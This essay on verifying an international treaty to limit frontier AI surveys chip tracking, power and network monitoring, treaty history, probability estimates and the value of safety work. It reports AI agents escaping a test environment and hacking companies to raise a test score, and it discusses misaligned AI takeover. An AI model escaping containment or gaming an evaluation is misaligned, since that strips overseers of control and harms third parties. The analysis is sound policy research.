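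Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips could still go undetected. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. A treaty would require the receiving country to help stop smugglers, which would be a great improvement unless that country was itself cheating.

Servers around the world could also check roughly where a chip is, because the delay in its reply to each server limits how far away it can be. American policymakers are increasingly interested in using this method to enforce export controls. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. They expect the method to need better-protected chips, whereas inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

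Satellites can find the largest data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are easier to mistake for ordinary buildings, and several could work together on one training run. Scher and Thiergart, who give the example of sites with 5,000 chips each, therefore prefer to track the chips themselves and search for secret buildings as a supplement.

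### Monitoring known chips

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a November 2026 test of how much they could learn from electricity alone. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The operator declared that the chip would only run a finished model or sit idle. Kimpson used recordings of those permitted activities to build a detector that flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training.

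The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that the operator had disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson reports that two earlier detectors, which had learned from examples of training, were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary conditions. They did much worse against some unfamiliar disguises, and in one case caught only 43%.

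The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If inspectors forget to record one permitted activity, the detector raises an alarm almost constantly whenever the chip does it, so they will notice the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to accept training and then miss the real violation without warning. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

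The experiment used one chip and a tiny model. At the same false alarm rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might manage this by responding only when many chips look suspicious together, as they would in a large training run, but they would have to test that at scale. The method is attractive because a current probe does not read any weights or customer data, and it is the closest equivalent in AI to the missile sensor of 1987.

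Network taps reveal more. They copy a sample of the data that passes between machines so that analysts can check whether it fits the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a tap that both sides could trust, but it does not cover undeclared chips. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot with taps on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing has set up H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and the team publishes its negative findings too. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes both projects, but it is the developers' own account and covers work under way, not results. According to Baker and colleagues, manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around individual chips to make all the traffic between them visible.

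Inspectors could also limit the network's speed instead of reading its traffic. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that run a finished model send out little more than its answers. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still serve customers efficiently but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code.

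The most complete evidence would come from the chips themselves. A chip with suitable security features could sign a record of the code and data it used, and a sealed version could block forbidden work. But a government would own the chips used to monitor it, and could try to hack them. Baker and colleagues cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of such technology. They also estimate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, but the world now has about five times as many frontier chips. China would have particular reason to distrust American-designed security features, especially if they could switch its chips off.

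Attaching a separate secure processor to each existing chip would avoid the need to replace all the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of this processor in less than two years.

To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of it and compare the results. If 1% of the parts were false and every repetition of a false part exposed it, 300 repetitions would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A clever cheater might invent a record that passes this test, so inspectors would need other tests too. They would also need the weights, the data and the code, which are the company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing cluster for which the inspecting side supplies and guards the machines, while the inspected side controls all information that leaves the building.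 Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computers "a tall order".

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Cameras can fill some of the gaps between visits. An independent agency could report only whether a country was complying and keep everything else secret, but Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it, and Iraq had good reason not to. Inspectors also need permission to visit undeclared sites. Because of the veto in MIRI's draft, its inspectors would mostly confirm what a country had already declared.

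Large projects are hard to keep secret because many people work on them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of exposing a secret project in a year, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them did. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%.

Real secrets are safer than this arithmetic suggests, because a government can choose loyal people, watch them and threaten their families. AI is also reducing the number of people a project needs. Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI did all the engineering, a project would still need some people, for example to build and maintain the data centres. But those people may not know what the chips are computing.

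Interviews have the same weakness, because a small team can rehearse its answers. Intelligence agencies do not need the other side's permission, but their record is mixed. American agencies failed to discover the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq then hid parts of it, and most of its biological weapons programme, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

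### What governments could verify if they signed now

Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even at short notice, although most of the methods they survey need years of research. They argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more access. This works only if the access meets the security requirement, and whether it does is a political judgement that engineers can't make for governments.

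The alternative is to turn the machines off. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that a pause on training signed today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would later allow the data centres to reopen. The writer disclaims expertise, but Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because a data centre's operator can cut the power to all its chips from one point. The AI researcher David Krueger went further in testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca, arguing that stopping chip production altogether would be more robust than relying on complicated technical checks.

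Inspectors could verify a shutdown treaty with equipment they already have. But a shutdown would also stop AI companies from selling access to their existing models, so they would have the most reason to fight the treaty that is easiest to verify.

### How much computing could stay hidden

Shutting down the known data centres would not affect chips that inspectors had failed to find. Suppose they track 98.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips, which leaves about 303,000 missing. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed for a year, or 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, the total is:

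303,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3.8 × 10^27 operations

This is 3,800 times the upper limit in MIRI's draft, 10^24, and the missing chips would pass that limit in under two and a half hours. Tracking 98.5% of chips would also be hard, because the 450,000 that smugglers reportedly took into China would alone be 2.2% of the total.

Hiding 303,000 working chips would be difficult. They would need about 300 megawatts, so a cheater would have to divide them among at least 30 sites to keep each site below the level that satellites reliably detect. Every site would need power, cooling and staff.

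A cheater with far fewer chips could still technically violate the halt. About 80 chips could perform 10^24 operations in a year, as could 32 chips running at the faster, lower-precision rate used to set the draft's 16-chip limit. To rule out a hidden cluster of 80 chips by counting alone, inspectors could lose track of at most about four chips per million.

Such a small violation would not be very dangerous, since dozens of existing models already exceed the limit. The serious danger would come from a violation closer in scale to the 303,000 chips, so inspectors could miss many small violations and still prevent the worst ones.

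Those chips would matter less under a slowdown. The other 19.9 million would still be running, with about 66 times as much computing power, so legal projects would probably stay ahead of a secret one. If the secret project were discovered, rivals could speed up immediately. Under a halt, legal projects would stand still, and the cheater's lead would grow every month. A slowdown would lose some of this advantage if it turned into a long pause, as Plan A proposes for the mid-2030s.

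The main weakness of a slowdown is that cheating could be hidden in the known data centres. If inspectors can account for the work of the 19.9 million declared chips only to within 5%, that margin could hide about 1.3 × 10^28 operations a year, more than three times what the missing chips could perform. A halt that switches the machines off doesn't have this problem, so a slowdown depends more heavily than a halt does on accurate sensors and repeated training runs, the methods furthest from ready.

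### How limits on compute weaken

Better algorithms help cheaters by reducing the number of chips they need. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's draft assumes, a project that needs 303,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in three years and 1,250 in five. The project would be close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find after three years and far below it after five. Faster chips would reduce the number needed further.

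Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation shrinks. Inspectors can still follow new chips and monitor known ones, because they deal with each chip individually. Delaying a treaty makes it harder to verify, because if inspectors find and register nearly all existing chips while violations still require large clusters, fewer will be missing when small clusters become dangerous.

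MIRI's proposed ban on research into more efficient training would keep cheating detectable for longer, but research leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre, and a few people could continue it in secret with a small number of chips. Better methods of distributed training would also let a cheater spread the remaining chips over dozens of ordinary buildings.

A cheater may not need a large training run. A legal cluster of 16 H100s could reach the draft's limit on further training of an existing model, 10^23 operations, in about ten weeks. After that, only the operator's honesty or an informer would keep the cluster from training further. The cheater could start with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or steal a better one. Baker and colleagues designed their system for thousands of chips running for months, so most of its layers would miss someone using a stolen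 model on a small cluster. Scher and Thiergart therefore include protecting model weights in the work that governments need to start early.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute or capability could last indefinitely. They think verification could instead be used to monitor the most advanced systems while others prepare defences against abilities that will eventually spread. Governments could allow more time for this by restricting chip production, at considerable cost. This aim is more modest than a decades-long halt and fits better with Plan A.

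## Estimate the chance of signature in time

Governments would have to sign a treaty on frontier AI before companies build the systems it would forbid. Past treaties, published forecasts and a step-by-step calculation each give a rough estimate of that chance, but each can mislead for a different reason.

### How long past treaties took

The table counts from the first formal proposal by a government or legislator. A different starting point would change some of the figures by years.

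| Treaty | First proposal | Signature | Entry into force | Proposal to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | US senator, December 1920 | February 1922 | August 1923 | 1 year 2 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | India, April 1954 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9 years 4 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland, October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 9 years 9 months |
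| Biological Weapons Convention | United Kingdom, August 1968 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 3 years 8 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Soviet Union and allies, March 1972 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 20 years 10 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Nordic countries, 1983 | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 4½ years |

The treaties in the table took a median of about seven years from proposal to signature and eight from proposal to entry into force. The table leaves out failed negotiations, so the full record is worse. The World Disarmament Conference opened in 1932 with some 60 countries and collapsed two years later, and talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty since they began in 2014. The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe helps explain why successes are rare.

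The strongest signatories also gave up little under most of these treaties. The test ban let the superpowers continue testing underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its programme. The Montreal Protocol restricted a civilian industry, but that industry was developing substitutes.

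The Washington Naval Treaty did require a real sacrifice, and it was also the fastest to be signed. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers and naming the British and Japanese ships that should also be scrapped. Five powers signed twelve weeks later. Japan had demanded 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams, so Hughes knew it would settle for 60%. All the governments wanted to save money. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead, and Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. Rivals can therefore move quickly when the leader opens with a large, specific concession, but neither the US nor China has made one on AI.

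### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for a treaty on superintelligence is the American attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In September 1944, two leaders of American wartime science, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, predicted that a rival could catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought only international agreements could prevent secret research and surprise attacks. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946.

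In March, an American committee published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had largely shaped. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant outside the authority would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge whether a country's plant was peaceful. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

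President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it stricter. Under his version, punishment for violations would be certain, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the control system was working. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams's 2005 history for the Carnegie Endowment).

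Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto. Only the United States had any bombs, about nine. Each government was asking the other to go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would admit foreign inspectors and give up its secret bomb programme while the Americans still had their bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would give up its bombs with no way to check that nobody else was building any.

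On 31 December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American approach. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* (2026), negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The superpowers first accepted a limit on their nuclear weapons in the Partial Test Ban Treaty, 17 years after Baruch's speech.

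Baruch's additions made the plan easier to refuse, but a gentler version might have failed too, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, before the commission existed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, draw a more hopeful lesson, that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* names two conditions that help, which are a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. Both existed in 1946, and everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city. That was enough to win the plan ten votes, but it also needed the agreement of the Soviet Union, the one rival that was behind and expected to catch up.

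### Treaties between hostile governments

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It took about a year to negotiate and entered into force in 2011. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding limit for the first time in decades.

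David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, had expected no better outcome. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), he argues that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, so they will not accept limits on the forces they need to do it. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's maxim that arms control works best when it is needed least, since friends can easily agree on limits they don't need. Trachtenberg favours talking to rivals but not negotiating with them.

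His argument is stronger on whether treaties work than on whether governments sign them. He complains that Moscow built up its missiles after the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but Moscow did sign that treaty. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) shows that rivals have reached agreements when relations were bad as well as when they were good. Its main example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Washington and Moscow agreed on even though the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 treaty with a large radar. They did not settle the radar dispute until 1989.

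The test ban is better evidence than the 1987 treaty that hostile governments can reach an agreement. The governments that signed the test ban had nearly gone to war over Cuba less than a year earlier. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty, Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983, when relations were at their worst, and the two sides signed only after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power and begun to change Soviet policy. Hostility between Washington and Beijing therefore doesn't rule out a treaty, but both Cold War agreements took years to negotiate.

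### How much time AI leaves

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass the best human researchers range from the next few years to the 2040s. On 5 June 2026, about 1,700 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a median date of 30 May 2028 for "weakly general AI", which must pass a set of tests much easier than frontier research. On another of the site's pages, *Forecasting AI Futures*, 332 forecasters in October 2025 expected the first superintelligence about 32 months after weakly general AI. Adding 32 months to the median date gives early 2031. This date is rough because different people answered the questions at different times. In Plan A's story, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if nobody slows down.

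Surveys of researchers have given later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites one from 2023 in which the median answer was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060, so these forecasts are not very stable. Experts have also underestimated AI's progress on a more specific question. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave only about a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported.

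If negotiators have until early 2031, they have about four years. Only the naval treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention went from proposal to signature that fast, though the Montreal Protocol came close. Only the naval treaty also entered into force within four years. For AI, the period from proposal to signature may not have begun, because neither the United States nor China has formally proposed a limit on frontier models to the other. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes current efforts as "still in very early stages". If the 2047 date is right, almost any of the timelines in the table would be fast enough, but governments that believe that date will feel little urgency.

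History can also be turned into a crude probability. The United States and China have both joined multilateral weapons treaties, but the two have never signed a treaty of their own that limits either side's weapons. Start from China's first nuclear test in 1964, which makes 62 years without one. A simple statistical rule, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of a first occurrence in the next m years, after n years without any, at:

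m/(n + m + 1) = 4/(62 + 4 + 1) ≈ 6%

The American and Soviet record gives a higher estimate. Those governments accepted their first nuclear limit 18 years after Hiroshima. At a steady rate of one limit every 18 years, the chance of one within four years is about 20%. Both figures cover any limit on any weapon, so the chance of a demanding limit on AI should be lower than whichever one we choose.

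### What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts of an AI treaty come from Metaculus. A few, such as *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* and *AI Singularity (props)*, come from Manifold, a site where people bet with play money.

| Question | Site | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" | Metaculus | 4 June 2026 | 144 | 9% |
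| "US-China AGI-limiting treaty signed before 2030?" | Metaculus | 5 June 2026 | 110 | 5% |
| Both "party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development", by 2030 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 22 | 16% |
| The same kind of treaty "signed by the US and China" before 2030 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 26 | 26% |
| "international moratorium on frontier AGI development by EOY 2033" | Manifold | March 2026 | About 9 | 23% |
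| US–China agreement "restricting frontier AI research to mitigate extinction risks", before 2027 | Manifold | March 2026 | About 10 | 6% |

The figures for a treaty by 2030 range from 5% to 26%, mostly because the questions differ. A treaty that "controls or monitors" AI could require the two countries only to report large training runs, while an "AGI-limiting" treaty must restrict what companies build. Becoming a party usually requires ratification, which may explain why forecasters thought it less likely than signing. The 9% for an agreement before 2029 is higher than the 5% for a treaty a year later, presumably because an agreement doesn't have to be binding.

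Manifold would count a moratorium if all the major powers adopted an enforced halt, or if an American-led coalition adopted one and threatened to impose it on everyone else, so a moratorium could count without China's signature.

Some of these forecasts also come from very few people. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that both countries would be party to a treaty by 2030 at 19%, three percentage points higher than in October. With 22 forecasters, a handful of new answers can cause a change of that size. Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel* describes an even smaller market on the betting site Polymarket, where seven people had traded $72 in total as of May 2026. The two 2026 Metaculus forecasts deserve the most weight because each has more than 100 forecasters, but both predate the July break-ins and the September summit.

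Long-range forecasts by informed people can have some value. *Long range subjective probability* examined predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. However, the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, and AI changes quickly.

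Foreign policy experts are also pessimistic. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a Council on Foreign Relations survey that collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. More than 80% of respondents expected AI governance in 2035 to be more fragmented than coherent. The largest group thought a US–China agreement was the most likely route to binding multilateral rules, but the survey did not measure how likely respondents thought such an agreement was. In a companion article, Brandt and Segal call the agreement "a dim prospect". The respondents were members and contacts of the council, and 84% were in North America, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion in Beijing.

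### An estimate by stages

Another approach is to split the event into steps and multiply their probabilities. The numbers below are illustrative guesses for a treaty that limits the development of frontier AI:

- Both governments want it: 0.5
- They agree on terms: 0.5
- They can verify it: 0.6
- They bring it into force: 0.7
- All this happens in time: 0.5

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

The result is about 5%, but this estimate is imprecise. Adding 0.1 to the probability of every stage raises it to 12%, and subtracting 0.1 lowers it to 2%. The first probability, 0.5, is probably too high, since Trump's condition that the United States must not fall to second place would rule out most limits. Lowering it to 0.2 reduces the result to 2%.

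Some stages can also be skipped. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any means of verifying it, and dropping the verification stage raises the estimate to about 9%. People seldom give any single stage more than 90%, so splitting the same treaty into ten stages instead of five will usually lower the estimate.

The most serious problem is that the steps depend on each other. Multiplying their chances is correct only if each number is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have succeeded, but people tend to judge each step by how the world looks today. A single frightening event could make both governments want a treaty, soften their terms, persuade them to admit inspectors and speed up ratification.

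Participants in a 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute imagined such a chain. Terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries, mixing real secrets with fakes, and the scandal unites governments behind a pause. The United States proposes a treaty banning the largest training runs. China resists, then accepts because its access to chips depends on joining. Chip suppliers have to install tracking. This is fiction from a small group, but it shows how one shock could affect every stage.

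The following table assumes a 20% chance of such a shock. The average for each stage, weighted by the chance of each world, is the same as before.

| Stage | Original guess | With a shock (20%) | Without one (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| They agree on terms | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.425 |
| They can verify it | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| They bring it into force | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
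| In time | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| All five | 5% | 36% | 3% |

The overall chance is now 0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 3%, or about 9%, almost double the first estimate. More than three-quarters of it comes from the worlds with a shock. Dependence can also lower the chance. For example, a sudden leap in AI capabilities might make governments want a treaty but leave them too little time to negotiate one.

The 20% is a guess, but some evidence supports its size. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurred, would occur by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

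A 5 to 10% chance that both countries sign a binding limit on frontier development by the end of 2030 fits the larger forecasts and the staged estimate. A treaty on reporting incidents would be considerably more likely, because it would require much less and the two governments already have a channel to build on.

### Whether the July break-ins moved governments

The higher estimate assumes that a shock would bring governments together. The events of July 2026 partly test that assumption. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Axios reported that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its own models that month.

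Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes the response up to early September. Both companies paused training of their new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and some members of Congress demanded hearings, but it was unclear whether the federal government was investigating. American officials reportedly suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves". On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". China's state broadcaster asked in a post why Washington wanted limits on Chinese models before it had investigated its own companies.

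The think tank, which favours Democratic policies, proposed five results for the September talks. The governments achieved two of them by setting up an emergency channel and scheduling further meetings. They did not announce a shared definition of a genuine AI security threat, a commitment to publish safety research or a joint statement by the two presidents about losing control of AI. The break-ins may have contributed little even to the two results achieved, because the governments had already announced channels for consultation on AI in May.

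The US government had taken a stronger step before the July disclosures. On 12 June, it used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, which were then off the market for weeks. A government that thinks its security is at stake can restrict its own companies in a day without having to trust a rival, and nothing it learns from doing so obliges it to negotiate.

The events of July were a mild shock, since nobody died and the companies contained the damage. More than 70% of the Council on Foreign Relations' respondents thought a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent, and they may be right about a worse one. But large shocks have a mixed record. The Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline within eight months and the test ban within ten, but negotiators had already spent years on the ban. Hiroshima was a far greater shock, but the Baruch Plan still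 failed because the shock did not change who was ahead. An AI disaster could also drive the rivals further apart if each blamed the other's models. The events of July therefore support an estimate in the lower half of the 5 to 10% range, unless the next shock is much worse and a text that both governments could accept already exists.

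## Rank safety work by how much it depends on a treaty

The chance of a treaty is only 5 to 10%, but raising it can still be worthwhile if a treaty would make the future much safer. The value of preparing for failure likewise depends on how much the preparations would help. A short calculation can compare the two.

### The calculation

Let p be the chance that governments agree a treaty limiting frontier AI in time. Let V_T be the chance of a good outcome if they do, and V_N the chance if they don't. The overall chance of a good outcome is:

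p × V_T + (1 − p) × V_N

Treaty work raises p by Δp, which adds Δp × (V_T − V_N) to expected value. No-treaty work raises V_N by ΔV_N, which adds (1 − p) × ΔV_N, because it helps only if there is no treaty.

Suppose the chance of a treaty, p, is 0.1 and a treaty would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.3. A no-treaty project that would raise V_N by 0.004, such as better monitoring of AI agents inside companies, is worth 0.9 × 0.004 = 0.0036. A treaty campaign that costs the same would have to raise p by 0.0036/0.3 = 0.012, from 0.1 to 0.112, to match it.

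The table changes one number at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Number changed | Value | Rise in p that treaty work needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.2 percentage points |
| p | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| p | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| V_T − V_N | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| V_T − V_N | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| ΔV_N | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| ΔV_N | 0.02 | 6.0 |

The chance of a treaty hardly affects the answer, though people argue about it most. It enters only through 1 − p, which stays close to 1 as long as a treaty is unlikely. The benefit of a treaty matters much more. The benefit of the no-treaty project can change the answer twentyfold and usually decides the comparison, but it is the hardest number to estimate because nobody can measure how much a research project lowers the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

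A low p can still count against treaty work indirectly, because it is often hard to make a very unlikely event more likely. If a campaign raised the odds of a treaty, p/(1 − p), by 10%, a 50% chance would rise to 52.4%, but a 10% chance would rise only to 10.9% and a 1% chance to 1.1%. To match the no-treaty project in the example, the campaign would have to raise the odds by about 14% if p is 0.1, and by about 27% if p is 0.05.

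The probability and the benefit must also refer to the same treaty. Combining the probability of an agreement to report incidents with the benefit of a halt will greatly overrate treaty work.

V_T also has to account for treaties that fail after signature. In the comments below Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the Plan A team estimated about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040. The team also sees about a 10% chance that a secret project would build AI that matches the best human experts by then without anyone noticing. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 90% if a treaty lasts and 60% if it collapses, the same as with no treaty. If half of treaties collapse, V_T is 75%, and the benefit of signing is 15 percentage points instead of 30. Treaty work would then need to raise p by 2.4 points.

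If a treaty collapsed, the world could be worse off than if nobody had signed it. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that chips would keep accumulating during a slowdown, so a new race might begin with 10 or 100 times as much compute. Plan A would therefore have governments destroy the new data centres if the deal broke down.

### Work that helps in both worlds, or harms one of them

Many projects affect more than one of the three numbers. The full value of a project is approximately:

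Δp × (V_T − V_N) + p × ΔV_T + (1 − p) × ΔV_N

A method for detecting hidden misalignment might raise both V_T and V_N by 0.004. It is then worth 0.004 whatever p is, so people who disagree about the chance of a treaty can still agree to fund it.

A sensor that works only in data centres open to foreign inspectors is at the other extreme. If its only effect were to make a treaty work better, then at p = 0.1 it would have to raise V_T by nine times as much as a no-treaty project raises V_N to be equally valuable. But better verification might also persuade governments to sign. Suppose the sensor raises V_T by 0.01 and p by half a percentage point. It is then worth 0.001 + 0.0015 = 0.0025, less than the no-treaty project's 0.0036. If the sensor also helped to enforce export controls and so raised V_N by 0.002, it would be worth 0.0043, more than the no-treaty project.

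Some projects help if there is no treaty but make a treaty less likely. An American company might extend its lead to have more time for safety later. If that raises V_N by 0.004 but makes Beijing suspicious enough to lower p by two percentage points, the net effect is 0.0036 − 0.006 = −0.0024, which makes the future slightly more dangerous.

Treaty work can also do harm. The United States could pause alone to show good faith, which might raise p by one percentage point and so raise expected value by 0.003. But if China then took the lead and used it recklessly, V_N might fall by 0.005, which would lower expected value by 0.0045. With p at 0.1, a loss in the no-treaty world counts nine times as much as an equal gain in the treaty world, so supporters of such gestures have to consider what happens if the other side doesn't respond.

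Safety research can also speed up the race. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. An estimate of ΔV_N for a research project should subtract the harm from any such speedup.

### Greenblatt's plans

So far V_N has been a single number, but a future without a treaty could involve a determined American government, one cautious company, or nobody who takes the danger seriously. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the possibilities by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment. Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, and later co-wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario whose plans have the same letters but slightly different definitions. "Takeover" means misaligned AI seizing control from people, and a "handoff"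 means leaving further safety work to AI systems that people have some reason to trust.

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | Work that suits it | Chance | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Very large safety programmes while capability rises slowly | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | Concentrated safety work during the lead | 10% | 13% |
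| C | The leading company will spend its own lead | 2–9 months | Urgent misalignment work, then a quick and possibly clumsy handoff | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company cares | Almost none | Getting safety research out of AI systems with little compute, and preparing a handoff | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody acts | None | Building political will | 15% | 75% |

Charbel Raphael, who criticised the framework in a comment, multiplied each plan's chance by its takeover risk and added the results to get a total risk of about 38%. Plans D and E account for more than four-fifths of that risk. If only Plan A counts as a treaty and a good outcome means avoiding takeover, V_T is 93% and V_N averages about 60%. The benefit of a treaty is then 33 percentage points, close to the 0.3 in the example.

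That average may exaggerate the value of treaty work, because the value depends on which future the treaty replaces. By Greenblatt's figures, replacing Plan D with Plan A cuts the risk by 38 percentage points, but replacing Plan B with Plan A cuts it by only 6. A government willing to negotiate a treaty on misalignment might otherwise have chosen something like Plan B. If that were always so, treaty work would need to raise p by 6 percentage points, not 1.2, to match the no-treaty project. If a treaty instead followed a sudden crisis in a world heading for Plan D, the required rise would be slightly under one percentage point.

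Smaller increases in political will can be just as valuable. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan D lowers total risk by 0.30 points. The same shift from D to C lowers it by 0.25, and from B to A by only 0.06. Greenblatt concludes that people should mostly try to advance Plans C and D, and he stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. His numbers support this if those people can be influenced.

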